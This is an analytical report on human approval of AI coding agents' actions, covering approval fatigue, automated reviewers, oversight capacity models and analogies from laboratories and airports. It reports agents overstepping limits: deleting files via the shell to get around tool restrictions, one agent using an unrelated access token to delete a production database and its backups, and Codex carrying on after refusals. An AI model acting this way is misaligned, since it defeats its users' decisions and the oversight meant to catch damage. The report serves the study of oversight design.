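Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it, though approving it did no damage. The automated reviewer then judged the same commands.

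| | Reviewer blocked the command | Reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused the command | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the reviewer caught 89%. The testers would also have added little as a second check, because they stopped only six of the 116 commands that the reviewer missed. At their usual rate, they would have stopped about 16.

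Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session caught it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who saw it after 50 or more prompts. The drop may reflect approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one such command, so the early and late results come from different people. Unless the experimenters placed the command at random, the testers who saw it late may have been those who clicked through prompts fastest. Fatigue also can't explain most of the misses, because about 83% of the testers who saw the command early still approved it. If shorter sessions had kept everyone as alert as the early group, the overall catch rate would have risen only from 13.6% to about 17%.

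One swapped prompt per person also isn't enough to measure how much carefulness varies between testers. The average of about one dangerous command caught in seven could mean that every tester would catch about that share, in which case almost everyone is safer with the automated reviewer. It could also mean that one tester in seven would catch nearly every dangerous command and the others would catch none. In that case, a default that removes approval prompts would make the careful testers less safe.

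The setting may have made people careless, because they were working in a test project where a mistaken deletion would do them no harm. People probably take more care with their own code. But people are usually more careful when they know they are being evaluated, and these commands were meant to be obviously dangerous. Real cases can be harder to judge. For example, deleting a database is disastrous unless it is a spare copy, and the owner may know whether it is when the reviewer doesn't. Anthropic also doesn't report how many safe commands the testers refused. In March its reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

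Anthropic sells Claude Code, which is more useful for long tasks when it interrupts people less. The company reports that business customers using auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests (sets of proposed changes to a shared codebase). An outside team should repeat the experiment on people's own projects. But modest corrections would not close the gap, because even if people caught dangerous commands four times as often in their own code, they would still catch only 54% of them.

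Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. This is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode and the figures cover only flagged sessions. Hypothetically, if each mode had 100,000 sessions, but auto mode sessions were longer and so set off more alarms, the systems might flag 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto mode sessions. The same percentages would then give 63 harmful manual sessions and 72 harmful auto mode sessions, so auto mode would look safer among flagged sessions while causing slightly more harm overall.

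Anthropic still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. That advice relies on users reading the approval requests for those changes far more carefully than the testers read theirs.

### From approving to interrupting

Six months before the default changed, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that experienced users were already giving up approval of individual actions. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work Claude does between the user's message and the point where it stops.

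Anthropic concludes that these users have moved from approving each action beforehand to letting the agent run and intervening when something goes wrong.

Some of the difference between new and experienced users may exist because heavy users were more willing to trust the agent from the start. The figures on automatic approval and interruptions cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study came out in February had averaged about five a day. Following the same people over time would show whether experience changes their habits.

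The interruptions are also a poor measure of how well users guard against danger. Users most often interrupted to give Claude missing technical information or a correction (32%). Another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% when the user already had enough help to continue alone. A correction might prevent damage, but many of these interruptions would have happened even with a perfectly safe agent. Timing also limits what an interruption can prevent. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, and the longest one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes, so to catch a bad command as it starts, a user has to react quickly in a short turn or keep watching throughout a long one.

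The study gives some support for delegation. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Only 0.8% of the actions that customers' agents took through Anthropic's programming interface seemed irreversible, though that is about 8,000 of the almost one million actions sampled. Some form of human involvement accompanied 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on the most complex, partly because approving every step of a long task is impractical. These figures rely on Claude's own classification of the records, and some agents may have had human checks that Anthropic couldn't see.

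### When agents damage files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of programming agents misusing files. "YOLO mode" is programmers' slang for letting an agent act without asking. Of these reports, 158 describe actual harm, such as erased drives and lost personal documents. The rest describe attacks that researchers demonstrated or weaknesses that had not yet hurt anyone.

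User review was a factor in 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, the user had let actions run without individual approval. One person turned off the delete protection in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, so that the agent could remove duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. Blanket approvals usually fail this way, because the user has a particular job in mind but the permission stays in place after that job is done.

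In 31 reports, the prompt didn't include enough information for the user to judge the command. A prompt shows the command but not what it will do to the files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, and even a user who reads every character can't see what the script contains. Being more alert would not help this user, who, like Cigna's doctors, lacks the information to decide.

The user is only part of the explanation. Mistakes by the AI model contributed to 168 reports and failures in the surrounding software to 218, and many reports fall into more than one group. In 77 cases the agent got around a restriction by using the shell. For instance, some products stopped an agent from deleting a file with the product's file tool but let it delete the same file with a shell command.

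Since people rarely report uneventful sessions, the study can't show how likely a session without prompts is to go wrong.

Zhong and colleagues also built a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them, so the user decides after the agent has finished its work but before the changes become permanent. In eight of 11 tests with hidden damage, the agent noticed and reversed the damage. In the other three, the user could still reject the changes.

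### What programmers say about approving

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao et al., October 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that having to approve everything defeats the purpose of a faster tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

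These answers are hard to reconcile with the 13.6% catch rate in Anthropic's experiment, although the two studies involved different people. Utah's judges were similarly surprised to learn how fast they had approved warrants. Some respondents probably overestimate how careful they are, while others may read every word and still miss the danger because it isn't shown in the prompt.

About 77% of the respondents said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, and 56% said they would never give an agent full administrator access. If they do as they say, the average catch rate for dangerous commands understates how carefully they treat the worst ones. Anthropic could check this by comparing catch rates for different kinds of dangerous command in its existing data.

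Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a preference. Someone who clicks "allow" 50 times may trust the agent, or may have a deadline in three hours. Software that learns from those clicks to approve similar requests turns a tired person's habit into a standing rule. Salerno and colleagues also describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Rules people wrote in advance blocked less overreach than having people approve each action or having an AI model decide. Most of the rules were "ask me", which sent the decision back to the same person later in the day. People then explicitly approved most of the actions that overstepped.

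Refusing a request doesn't always settle the matter either. One interviewee turned down several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on another way. He couldn't tell whether it was still respecting his refusals.

### What rival products do by default

The table shows what several programming agents do by default when changing a file with their built-in tools. It combines the comparison by Zhong and colleagues with the companies' documentation.

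| Product | File inside the project | File outside the project |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, manual mode | Asks the user | Asks the user |
| Claude Code, auto mode (now the default) | Goes ahead | Automated reviewer decides |
| Codex | Goes ahead | Asks the user |
| GitHub Copilot in VS Code | Asks the user | Blocked |
| Gemini CLI | Asks the user | Blocked |
| OpenCode | Goes ahead | Asks the user |
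| Cursor | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |

Codex, like Claude Code, can use an automated reviewer, but OpenAI makes the user the default approver. OpenAI says people have to enable automated review in the desktop app's settings before they can select it. Despite this default, automated review accounted for most of the desktop app's use inside OpenAI by the end of April, measured by the amount of text processed.

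Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect of that change with a snapshot of 10,000 actions. Codex carried out 9,280 of them inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, where nobody reviewed them. Under manual approval, a person would have had to review the other 720. The automated reviewer approved 713 of these and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and asked a person after the other three. The reviewer caught about 90% of overeager actions in artificial tests, but Trębacz and colleagues caution that testers sometimes misled it and that it does not check what an agent does inside the sandbox.

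GitHub's Copilot leaves more decisions to the user than Claude Code's auto mode does. In October GitHub (2026) released an optional mode in which an AI model approves requests that are clearly safe and sends all the others to the user. In Claude Code's auto mode, a blocked agent usually tries another approach before anyone is told. Some agents for other work also offer a choice between manual, automated and no approval. Snowflake, a data company, offers all three for an agent that can change customers' databases, though the automated version is still in preview.

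Some agents never gave users authority to approve individual actions, so that authority hasn't drifted in these products. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 products, found that Perplexity's Comet and Browser Use's agent, which both operate web browsers, gave users no way to step in once a task had begun.

Companies that stop asking a person to approve each command often rely on one to review the finished work. At Adobe and Nuro, according to Anthropic, agents run in auto mode and engineers receive completed pull requests. But software can now do that review too. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced on 1 September that organisations could let Copilot give the approval, although the feature is off by default. Claude Code's reviewer, by default, blocks the agent from merging a pull request that no human has approved. An organisation that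 relaxes that rule and accepts Copilot's approval as enough could change its shared code without a person approving either the commands or the result.

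## What does the pattern predict for AI agents?

If the pressures that moved approval authority down in armies and companies also act on AI agents, five things should happen. Logs of permissions and approvals, together with seeded tests, could disprove each prediction.

| Prediction | What to measure | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Standing permissions grow faster than refusals | Standing rules in force per user, and refusals per 1,000 requests | Users delete rules as fast as they add them, or refusals grow just as quickly |
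| Approval moves from managers to users, then to standing rules, then to automated reviewers | Who gave the final yes to each consequential action, month by month | The share approved by managers and users holds steady for a year |
| Emergency permissions stay in force after the emergency | Days from the end of the emergency to the removal of the permission | Most are gone within a month |
| Accidents bring a tightening that fades | Approvals required per 100 changes, before the accident and for two years after it | The added approvals are still there two years later |
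| People keep signing after they have stopped deciding | The share of actions with a named human approver, and the share of seeded bad cases those approvers catch | Approvers catch as many seeded cases as they did at the start |

### Permissions that pile up

The ratchet argument explains why standing permissions should accumulate. A standing rule ends a whole class of interruptions, while refusing a request stops only one action, and another request may arrive a minute later. A rule that is too broad causes no trouble on an ordinary day, so users have little reason to delete it. Anthropic's figures for Claude Code fit this pattern so far. By June 2026 the share of users with a standing rule for shell commands was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks, and the refusal rate fell from 7% in March to 3% in August.

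Users should have refused a larger share of the requests that still reached them if they were choosing their standing rules well. If 7 of every 100 requests deserve refusal and the rules remove 50 of the safe ones, a careful user would refuse 7 of the remaining 50, or 14%. The refusal rate instead fell to 3%, which could mean that the agent improved, that the rules also covered bad requests, or that users had stopped checking. Since auto mode became the default, fewer Claude Code users see prompts, so products that still prompt users for approval now offer a better test.

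A high approval rate can become a reason to stop requiring approval. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a practice guide, discusses a DevOps.com article's proposal to let an agent perform a type of action alone once people approve about 95% of such requests unchanged. Irreversible actions would always need approval. The guide notes that the article states the 95% threshold without measuring it. Someone who approves every request without reading it has a 100% approval rate, so agents would gain independence soonest where people check least.

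*Hedwig* (Shukla, 2026) describes an experimental programming agent that goes further and turns a user's past approvals, refusals and corrections into standing policies. Because the agent also learns from refusals, its policies could become stricter over time. Counting how many policies loosen and how many tighten would show whether users make it more permissive or stricter.

The queueing arithmetic suggests that approval will move first from managers to users on the spot, and then to rules or programs, because each answers faster than the one before. Payments and contracts will be a better test of the first step than programming, because companies already have signing limits for them, whereas managers seldom approved a programmer's individual commands.

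There is little evidence on emergency permissions for agents. Israel's order of 7 October 2023 is a military precedent. The army later tightened some of the rules, but they stayed much looser than before the war. Claude Code's auto mode ignores broad standing rules, but these also stay in the user's settings and apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode.

In April 2026, an AI agent working for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, ran into a problem with its login details. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) reports that the agent found an access token, which works like a password for software, in a file unrelated to its task and used it to delete the company's production database and backups. Aquino doesn't link the token to an earlier emergency, but an emergency permission that nobody removes would create the same danger.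 An investigator should start from all the permissions granted during past emergencies, because a list of those still in force would omit the ones that were removed and make every exception look permanent.

Amazon required extra approvals for 90 days after its outages in March 2026, which offers a test of whether stricter requirements fade. The number of approvals required per change should return to its old level in the second half of the year. That return would be harmless if Amazon had meanwhile limited how much damage one change can do, so any count of approvals should also note such limits.

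### Are people still deciding?

There is more evidence that people keep approving actions after they have stopped checking closely. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents in public software projects, mostly during 2025. From the first half of each person's reviews to the second, approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments per review fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of their reviews. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

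The agents also improved during 2025, and the reviewers may have been right to trust them more. Yu and colleagues had no measure of the code's quality, but they point out that approval rose with a reviewer's own experience and hardly at all with the calendar date, which counts against general improvement in the agents as the explanation. The reviewers whose approvals rose most also cut their comments most, but this is weaker evidence because better code would also draw fewer comments. About 28% of the reviewers became less approving, and the reviewers as a group approved only 42% even in the last tenth of their reviews.

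Users still correct agents often. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real programming sessions, found that users interrupted the agent or pushed back after half of all prompts, and that the rate of interruptions was stable over time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's data that oversight changes form with experience rather than disappearing. That seems right for ordinary mistakes, but most of the pushback in *SWE-chat* came after the agent had finished its turn, which is too late to stop an irreversible action such as sending an email.

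Companies can measure which of these descriptions fits their own staff. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends tracking decision times, rejection rates and the share of proposals that people edit, and running seeded tests. Asking staff may also help. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), developers who found monitoring agents more demanding agreed more strongly that they approved code they did not fully understand.

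### How many requests can one person check?

Sending more actions to a person can make a system less safe, according to a model by Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. A program called a guard gives each action an agent proposes a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold go ahead, and the rest go to a person. That person's reliability, meaning the chance of stopping a dangerous action, depends on how many requests he or she has already reviewed:

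reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, load − *C*))

The load is the request's place in the sequence, and *C* is the number of requests the person can review before tiring. With *C* = 25, the person stops every dangerous action among the first 25 requests. Reliability then falls by 0.02 with each request, reaching 0.6 at the 45th and 0.2 at the 65th, and stays at 0.2 after that.

Turan applied the formula to 125 actions, mostly hard cases, 83 of which Turan had labeled dangerous. The table shows which share of actions sent to the person gave the best result, and compares it with sending every action.

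| Capacity (*C*) | Best share to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if all are sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, sending 64% of the 125 actions to the person let through about 35 of the 83 dangerous ones, including those the guard passed by itself. Sending all of them let through about 47, because safe requests used up the person's attention before some of the dangerous ones arrived.

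This result depends on the order of the requests. If the person saw the riskiest actions first, sending the rest afterwards could only help, since even a tired reviewer in the model stops a fifth of dangerous actions. But an agent often can't continue without an answer, so the person has to review many requests in the order they arrive.

Turan simulated reviewer fatigue and did not measure it in people. The finding that more review can do harm follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way. The formula leaves out rest, so it can't show how much a break would help. It also assumes that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes, which Turan acknowledges is optimistic. In Anthropic's experiment, even testers early in a session caught only about 17% of dangerous commands. With reviewers like these, more than 80% of dangerous actions would get through even if the guard sent them every action.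 The choice of threshold would then matter much less than finding a better reviewer.

It isn't always clear which actions a good reviewer should stop, either. Turan had an AI model judge the 125 actions in three roles. It called 87 of them safe in the pragmatic role but only 45 in the cautious role.

If real reviewers tire in roughly this way, the model gives one reason why stricter approval rules adopted after an accident might not last. A company that reacts by sending every action to a person could end up catching fewer bad actions than before. Its staff would then have good evidence that the new approvals don't work, and might drop them all when a smaller number would have helped.

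### Does overseeing agents erode the skill it needs?

In Turan's model, rest fully restores a reviewer's performance. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that even a rested reviewer gets worse over time: "oversight degrades the overseer".

A good overseer needs enough expertise to judge the work, an up-to-date picture of what the agent is doing, and the attention to notice when something is wrong. People maintain expertise by doing the work, but the agent now does it, and newcomers may never acquire that expertise. The overseer also loses track of the task while approving a stream of steps that rarely need intervention. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation. As a machine does more, its operator becomes less prepared to take over, but still has to do so in exactly the cases the machine can't handle.

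Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. Developers often use people's approvals to train and evaluate AI systems. A tired user approves a confident, easy summary more readily than a long one full of doubts. The confident summary is harder to check, but if the developer counts its approval as a success, the next version of the agent will produce more like it, even if the developer doesn't intend this.

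They also consider three objections:

- **People will adapt, as they did to search engines.** Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise while a plan unfolds. They also think agents are changing too fast for people to catch up.
- **Better explanations and logs will solve the problem.** They partly agree, but reply that a person needs the same fading skills to judge an explanation, and that a wrong explanation can mislead. Better tools also can't give a tired reviewer a rest or move the job to someone more competent.
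- **Well-aligned AI will make human oversight unnecessary.** They reply that nobody has demonstrated such systems and that current rules require oversight now. Training on human preferences won't produce them reliably if the people expressing the preferences have stopped checking.

The argument is plausible, but much of the evidence comes from people who used AI to write essays or answer questions, and little of it follows people over several years as they approve agents' actions. Anthropic's finding that experienced users interrupt more often somewhat supports the first objection. The reply to the third objection disputes that an automated reviewer would be perfectly aligned, but a company doesn't need perfect alignment to justify replacing a person who catches one dangerous command in seven.

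A company could test for skill loss by having half of its programmers work without an agent one day a week for a year, then asking all of them, while rested, to review agent actions that include some deliberately bad ones. If the programmers who had worked without an agent caught more of the bad actions, practice would be the likely reason. If both groups did equally badly, inattention or missing information would be a better explanation.

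### Where the comparison with armies and companies breaks

**The user is often also the approver.** At a chemical plant, the supervisor who wants an alarm switched off and the director who approves it are different people. The person who approves an agent's command usually wants the task finished, so the check lacks independence from the start. But people who use agents on their own files suffer the loss from a bad approval themselves, whereas Cigna's doctors did not. When an employee runs an agent on a company's systems, the loss falls on the company and its customers. Even so, 30.8% of the practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues said they were more careful with permissions at work than on personal projects.

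**Many actions can be undone.** A bombing can't be undone, but very few of the agent actions that Anthropic sampled seemed irreversible, so it is reasonable to let many of the others go ahead and check them later. However, whether an action can be undone depends on the circumstances. A deleted database can be restored while a backup exists, but the PocketOS agent deleted the backups too, and thirty hours later the founder was still working to restore service.

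Steps that are harmless individually can also cause harm together. An agent might copy a customer list into a folder, then make the folder public an hour later. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. A rule that exempts every reversible step from approval would miss this kind of harm.

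**Agents can make requests with almost no effort.** An officer proposing a strike or an engineer filling in a form has to spend time on it, which discourages some weak requests. An agent has no such limit, and a user can start another agent in seconds. Suppose each agent makes 11 requests an hour and the user needs 30 seconds to answer one. Ten agents would take up 55 minutes of every hour. With an eleventh, the user would fall behind even without taking a break, so some agents would have to wait or the user would have to read less. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report to the Australian government, includes oversight that saturates faster than people can intervene among the failures that motivate it. Drift that took years in an army could therefore take weeks with agents. Automation also makes drift easier to detect and reverse, because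 a company can insert thousands of seeded requests and restore an old permission setting in a moment.

**An automated reviewer may detect more than a person.** In the earlier cases, moving an approval down usually gave it to someone with less authority and often a narrower view. Moving it from a user to software could make review more careful, and in Anthropic's experiment the software did much better. Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), which simulated a day of an agent's work, did not find that advantage. People who approved each action themselves refused about 60% of the overreaching actions they saw. Among the first 94 participants analysed, personal approval blocked about six percentage points more overreach than automated review, a difference too small to be conclusive in a sample of that size. The automated reviewer's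 advantage seems to depend heavily on the task, the people and the software.

### What is lost when software approves

Even where an automated reviewer catches more problems than a person would, the organisation may lose someone who can answer for the decision. Lawyers exposed robo-signing partly by questioning Jeffrey Stephan under oath about what he had checked. A program can keep a better record than Stephan did, but nobody can discipline it or hold it liable. If it allows a disastrous command, the user, the administrator and the maker can each reasonably blame another, because the user never saw the command, the administrator only left the default setting on, and the maker did not choose the task.

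Requiring a person to sign off doesn't solve this. Someone who approves 400 commands a day without the means to judge them takes the blame for decisions made elsewhere. It would be fairer to make someone responsible for choosing and configuring the review software, since that person can test and change it.

The organisation also loses independence from the system's maker. Anthropic makes the agent and the reviewer, and ran or commissioned the tests that compared the reviewer with people. Boeing's employees similarly approved Boeing's aircraft, but the FAA could take that authority back. Anthropic has a strong interest in avoiding disasters, but also in selling an agent that rarely stops. In August it stopped charging subscribers for the reviewer's computing costs, which is good for users but makes it harder for an independent competitor to sell a reviewer. Anthropic also found that Claude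 Code pauses with questions for its users more often than they interrupt it. Those pauses are useful, but they mean that Anthropic's model selects many of the questions people decide.

A shared reviewer can also repeat the same mistake for every user. Suppose 1,000 users' agents all propose the same dangerous command. If each user has a 13.6% chance of catching it, about 136 will refuse, and some of them will probably warn others. If one automated reviewer misjudges that command every time, all 1,000 agents will run it, and there will be no refusals to alert anyone. The reviewer may still be much safer on average. If it always stops nine out of ten such commands, it would prevent 9,000 of 10,000 actions, while the users would prevent about 1,360.

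Using one company's software to check another company's agent restores some independence. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 39.1% of respondents used another tool or agent to check an agent's work. The check adds less if both products run on the same underlying model, because they are more likely to miss the same problems.

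## Which working arrangements keep approval careful as requests grow?

A second program can catch some of what a tired approver misses, but people can still review carefully for only so long each day. An organisation can limit how much each approver handles, test whether approvers are paying attention, or give them fewer, more important decisions. Medical laboratories and airports used limits and tests long before AI agents existed, so there is some evidence of how well both work under pressure.

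### One hundred slides a day

Technicians called cytotechnologists examine smears of cells under a microscope for early signs of cervical cancer. They send slides that look abnormal to a pathologist, but most slides they call negative never get a second look. The job resembles approving an agent's commands, because nearly every case is harmless and a hasty decision leaves the same record as a careful one.

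In November 1987 the Wall Street Journal described "Pap mills", laboratories that gave the people screening Pap smears an incentive to rush. *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* (Paxton, 2010) reports that some laboratories paid by the case or set quotas of more than 200 slides a day. Congress passed a law on laboratory quality in 1988, and the federal rules under it let a technician examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours. That limit assumes eight hours at the microscope and falls in proportion for a shorter day. *Informatics applied to cytology* gives the hourly maximum as 12.5 slides, or one every 4.8 minutes.

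Laboratories must record how many slides each technician examined and for how many hours, including work done elsewhere. A supervising pathologist sets each technician a personal limit and reviews it every six months. Experienced colleagues re-examine 10% of negative slides. Inspectors check the records, and if a technician went over the limit, the laboratory has to rescreen every slide that person examined that day. Robert Bredt, a pathologist who inspects laboratories, told Paxton that he had never seen a laboratory catch a breach itself. Staff compared the daily total with 100 slides but didn't work out the hourly rate.

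Faster review is probably less accurate. *The impact of speed and bias on the cognitive processes* cites research by Elsheikh and colleagues in which technicians' time per slide fell from 5 minutes to 3.7, equivalent to going from 96 slides to about 130 in eight hours. The share of slides they found abnormal fell from 10.4% to 8.3%, and false negatives rose from 3.8% to 7.0%.

The evidence for setting the limit at 100 is much weaker. Ann Moriarty, a pathologist who chaired a professional committee on the subject, told Paxton that the original numbers "were just decided upon without any scientific backing". She still believes the limits improved quality far more than mandatory testing of technicians, which she thinks mainly made people better at taking the test. But she also credits reviews of past slides, so it is hard to say how much the limits achieved alone.

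Because each technician has a limit, a laboratory with more slides needs more technicians. Managers can treat the legal maximum as a quota, although federal rules forbid this. Bredt estimated that 95% to 99% of technicians had a personal limit equal to the legal maximum, which suggests that few laboratories adjusted the limit to the person.

### When half a slide counts as a slide

In 2003 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved a device that picks out the parts of a slide most likely to be abnormal. A technician using it could examine up to 200 slides a day. The technician examines the whole slide only if something in the selected parts looks wrong, and otherwise calls the slide negative.

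For years, laboratories and inspectors disagreed about how to count a slide when a technician examined both selected parts of it and the whole slide. In 2010 the agencies settled on counting it as one and a half slides, and as half a slide if the technician examined only the selected parts. A technician who never needs a full examination can therefore examine 200 slides before reaching the limit of 100 counted slides. One who fully examines a fifth of them averages 0.7 per slide and has to stop at 142, and one who fully examines every slide has to stop at 66.

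Counting by effort is fairer than treating all slides alike, but it gives a technician under pressure a reason not to look further, because a full examination triples what the slide counts for. It also leaves the software to judge the unselected parts of most slides. Technicians are still under pressure to work faster. *Enhancing efficiency and improving turnaround time* presents a newer system as a response to staff shortages, growing volumes and short deadlines. The system shows technicians a gallery of cells chosen from each slide.

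Regulators can also raise the limits directly. New York currently allows a technician to examine up to 80 gynecologic slides a day, and a laboratory director can raise an individual technician's limit to as many as 96 if there is evidence that the technician is accurate. In August 2026, the New York State Department of Health proposed in *Specialty Requirements by Category* to raise the general maximum to 100 and delete the exception. Laboratories would still have to set personal limits and recheck 10% of negative slides, but a technician would no longer need an individual exception to go above 80.

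If a company limits each person to approving 30 agent requests a day, engineers can still put ten commands into each request. The company would do better to limit the expected reviewing time, and to measure that time rather than rely on estimates from the people making the requests.

### Fake weapons in real bags

Airport screeners decide within seconds whether the X-ray image of a bag shows anything dangerous, according to *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*. Because real weapons are rare, many airports use threat image projection, software that adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. After the screener decides, the software reveals that the weapon was fake. Many countries require the system, and airports also use it to identify screeners who miss too many threats, as Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger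 explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022).

Planted weapons measure screeners' attention and may also improve it by making weapons seem less rare. If screeners behave like the volunteers in the experiments by Wolfe and colleagues, planting a weapon in one bag in ten instead of one in a hundred would nearly halve the share of weapons they miss, but it would also interrupt the line ten times as often.

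Airports can't easily confirm that the planted images help screeners find real weapons, because screeners find so few. Sending staff through the checkpoint with dummy weapons in their luggage is a better test, since the screener then sees a real X-ray image. That test is much slower, so an airport could reserve it for checking whether screeners who score high on the planted images are better at finding weapons.

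The planted images can also be too easy to recognise. Riz à Porta and colleagues had screeners rate a representative sample of the images and found visible artifacts in about 24%. If a screener spots every flawed image but only 70% of the others, the measured catch rate is 77%. The score will rise further if the airport keeps reusing the same images, even if the screener gets no better at finding weapons.

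### Testing the people who approve agents' actions

In September 2026 a group working with MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks, circulated a draft that would bring similar tests to banks. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* proposes a standard description of what each agent may do and how closely people supervise it. At one level of supervision, a person must approve every material action after seeing exactly which account or file it will affect. At the next level, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is unsure.

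A bank could claim the stricter level only if its records showed that approvers were really deciding. Software would occasionally give an approver a proposal with a serious error, and would block the action if the approver let it through. The bank would also log how long approvals took and how often people edited or rejected proposals. If the logs showed that approvers were accepting proposals by reflex, the agent would count as working at the looser level, whatever its settings required.

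Signing without deciding normally has no consequences until something goes wrong. Under this proposal, the bank would lose its claim of human approval if approvers did this, and customers and regulators may care about that claim. In the draft's two worked examples, the claim also expires after a month, or sooner if the agent, its tools or its controls change materially.

Nobody yet knows how well this would work. The draft leaves open which patterns in the logs show careful review, and whether the tests predict how people respond to unusual cases in real work. It also calls for labour protections and safeguards against punitive use. An approver who could lose a bonus over one missed test has a reason to reject anything unusual, so the bank should also count the sound proposals that approvers reject.

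Small samples also make individual catch rates imprecise. If an approver gets 20 planted errors in a month and catches 14, their true catch rate could plausibly be from about 50% to 85%. A sample this size is enough to identify someone who approves everything, but not to rank colleagues.

Yu and colleagues suggest checks that take less effort for software teams, such as rotating reviewers and adding a second review when one person approves many agent-written changes in a row. A long run of approvals doesn't prove carelessness, because if 1% of changes deserve refusal, a perfect reviewer will still approve 100 in a row 37% of the time. Teams would do better to use long runs to choose which reviewers to test.

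### Making actions wait

Throttling means that when the approvers are fully occupied, further actions wait. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives a simple model of such a limit. If reviewers have *K* hours a day, then:

backlog tomorrow = max(0, backlog today + new work − *K*)

Reviewers never work more than *K* hours, however many requests arrive, so they don't have to hurry. But the formula doesn't limit the backlog. If an agent makes 40 requests a day and its approver can judge 30, 200 requests will be waiting after 20 working days, and clearing them would take the approver almost seven more days.

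A limit on approval requests has to slow the agent as well as protect the approver. In *Flow-by-Flow*, each submission beyond an allowance carries a penalty, which discourages the less valuable ones. The route for these extra submissions needs its own spare capacity, or a second queue forms. Reid and colleagues suggest limiting each reviewer's load and, when requests exceed that limit, adding a delay, pausing low-priority agents or bringing in more reviewers.

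Organisations resist throttling because everybody can see the delays it causes. They use agents to get work done faster, and a throttled agent sits idle while customers wait and competitors keep working.

Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how much a mistake costs. In this invented example, each sound action earns $50 and one request in 200 is bad. A careful approver judges 30 requests a day and catches 80% of the bad ones, while a hurried approver judges 60 and catches 20%.

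| Cost of a bad action | Average daily result, careful approver | Average daily result, hurried approver |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | Gain of about $1,300 | Gain of about $1,800 |
| $20,000 | Gain of about $900 | Loss of about $1,800 |

The careful approver does better once a bad action costs more than about $7,100. A company that throttles all actions, regardless of what a mistake would cost, will lose money on those where mistakes are cheap, and its staff will have a good argument for removing the throttle altogether.

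A visible queue can also make review less careful. In the model in *Queue & AI* (2026), every extra minute spent checking one piece of AI work delays everything behind it, and reviewers check more selectively as the queue grows. An approver who can see 200 waiting requests is under that pressure even if the rules allow ten minutes for each. It may help to show approvers one request at a time and send the queue length to a manager who can pause the agents.

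Throttles usually weaken through exceptions. A company will want a faster review for real emergencies, but anyone tired of waiting can call a request urgent. Giving each team a fixed number of urgent requests a month would force the team to choose which requests get the label. The company could also count how many requests labelled urgent had a deadline that ordinary review would have missed.

### Fewer, larger decisions

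A company can require approval for fewer of the agent's actions instead of slowing the agent down. Four common arrangements do this, and each leaves something unreviewed.

| Arrangement | What a person still decides | What nobody reviews beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the plan | The goal and the main steps | Details the agent fills in later, and departures from the plan |
| Sort by reversibility | Actions that are hard to undo | Reversible actions, and hard-to-undo ones that the software has put in the wrong group |
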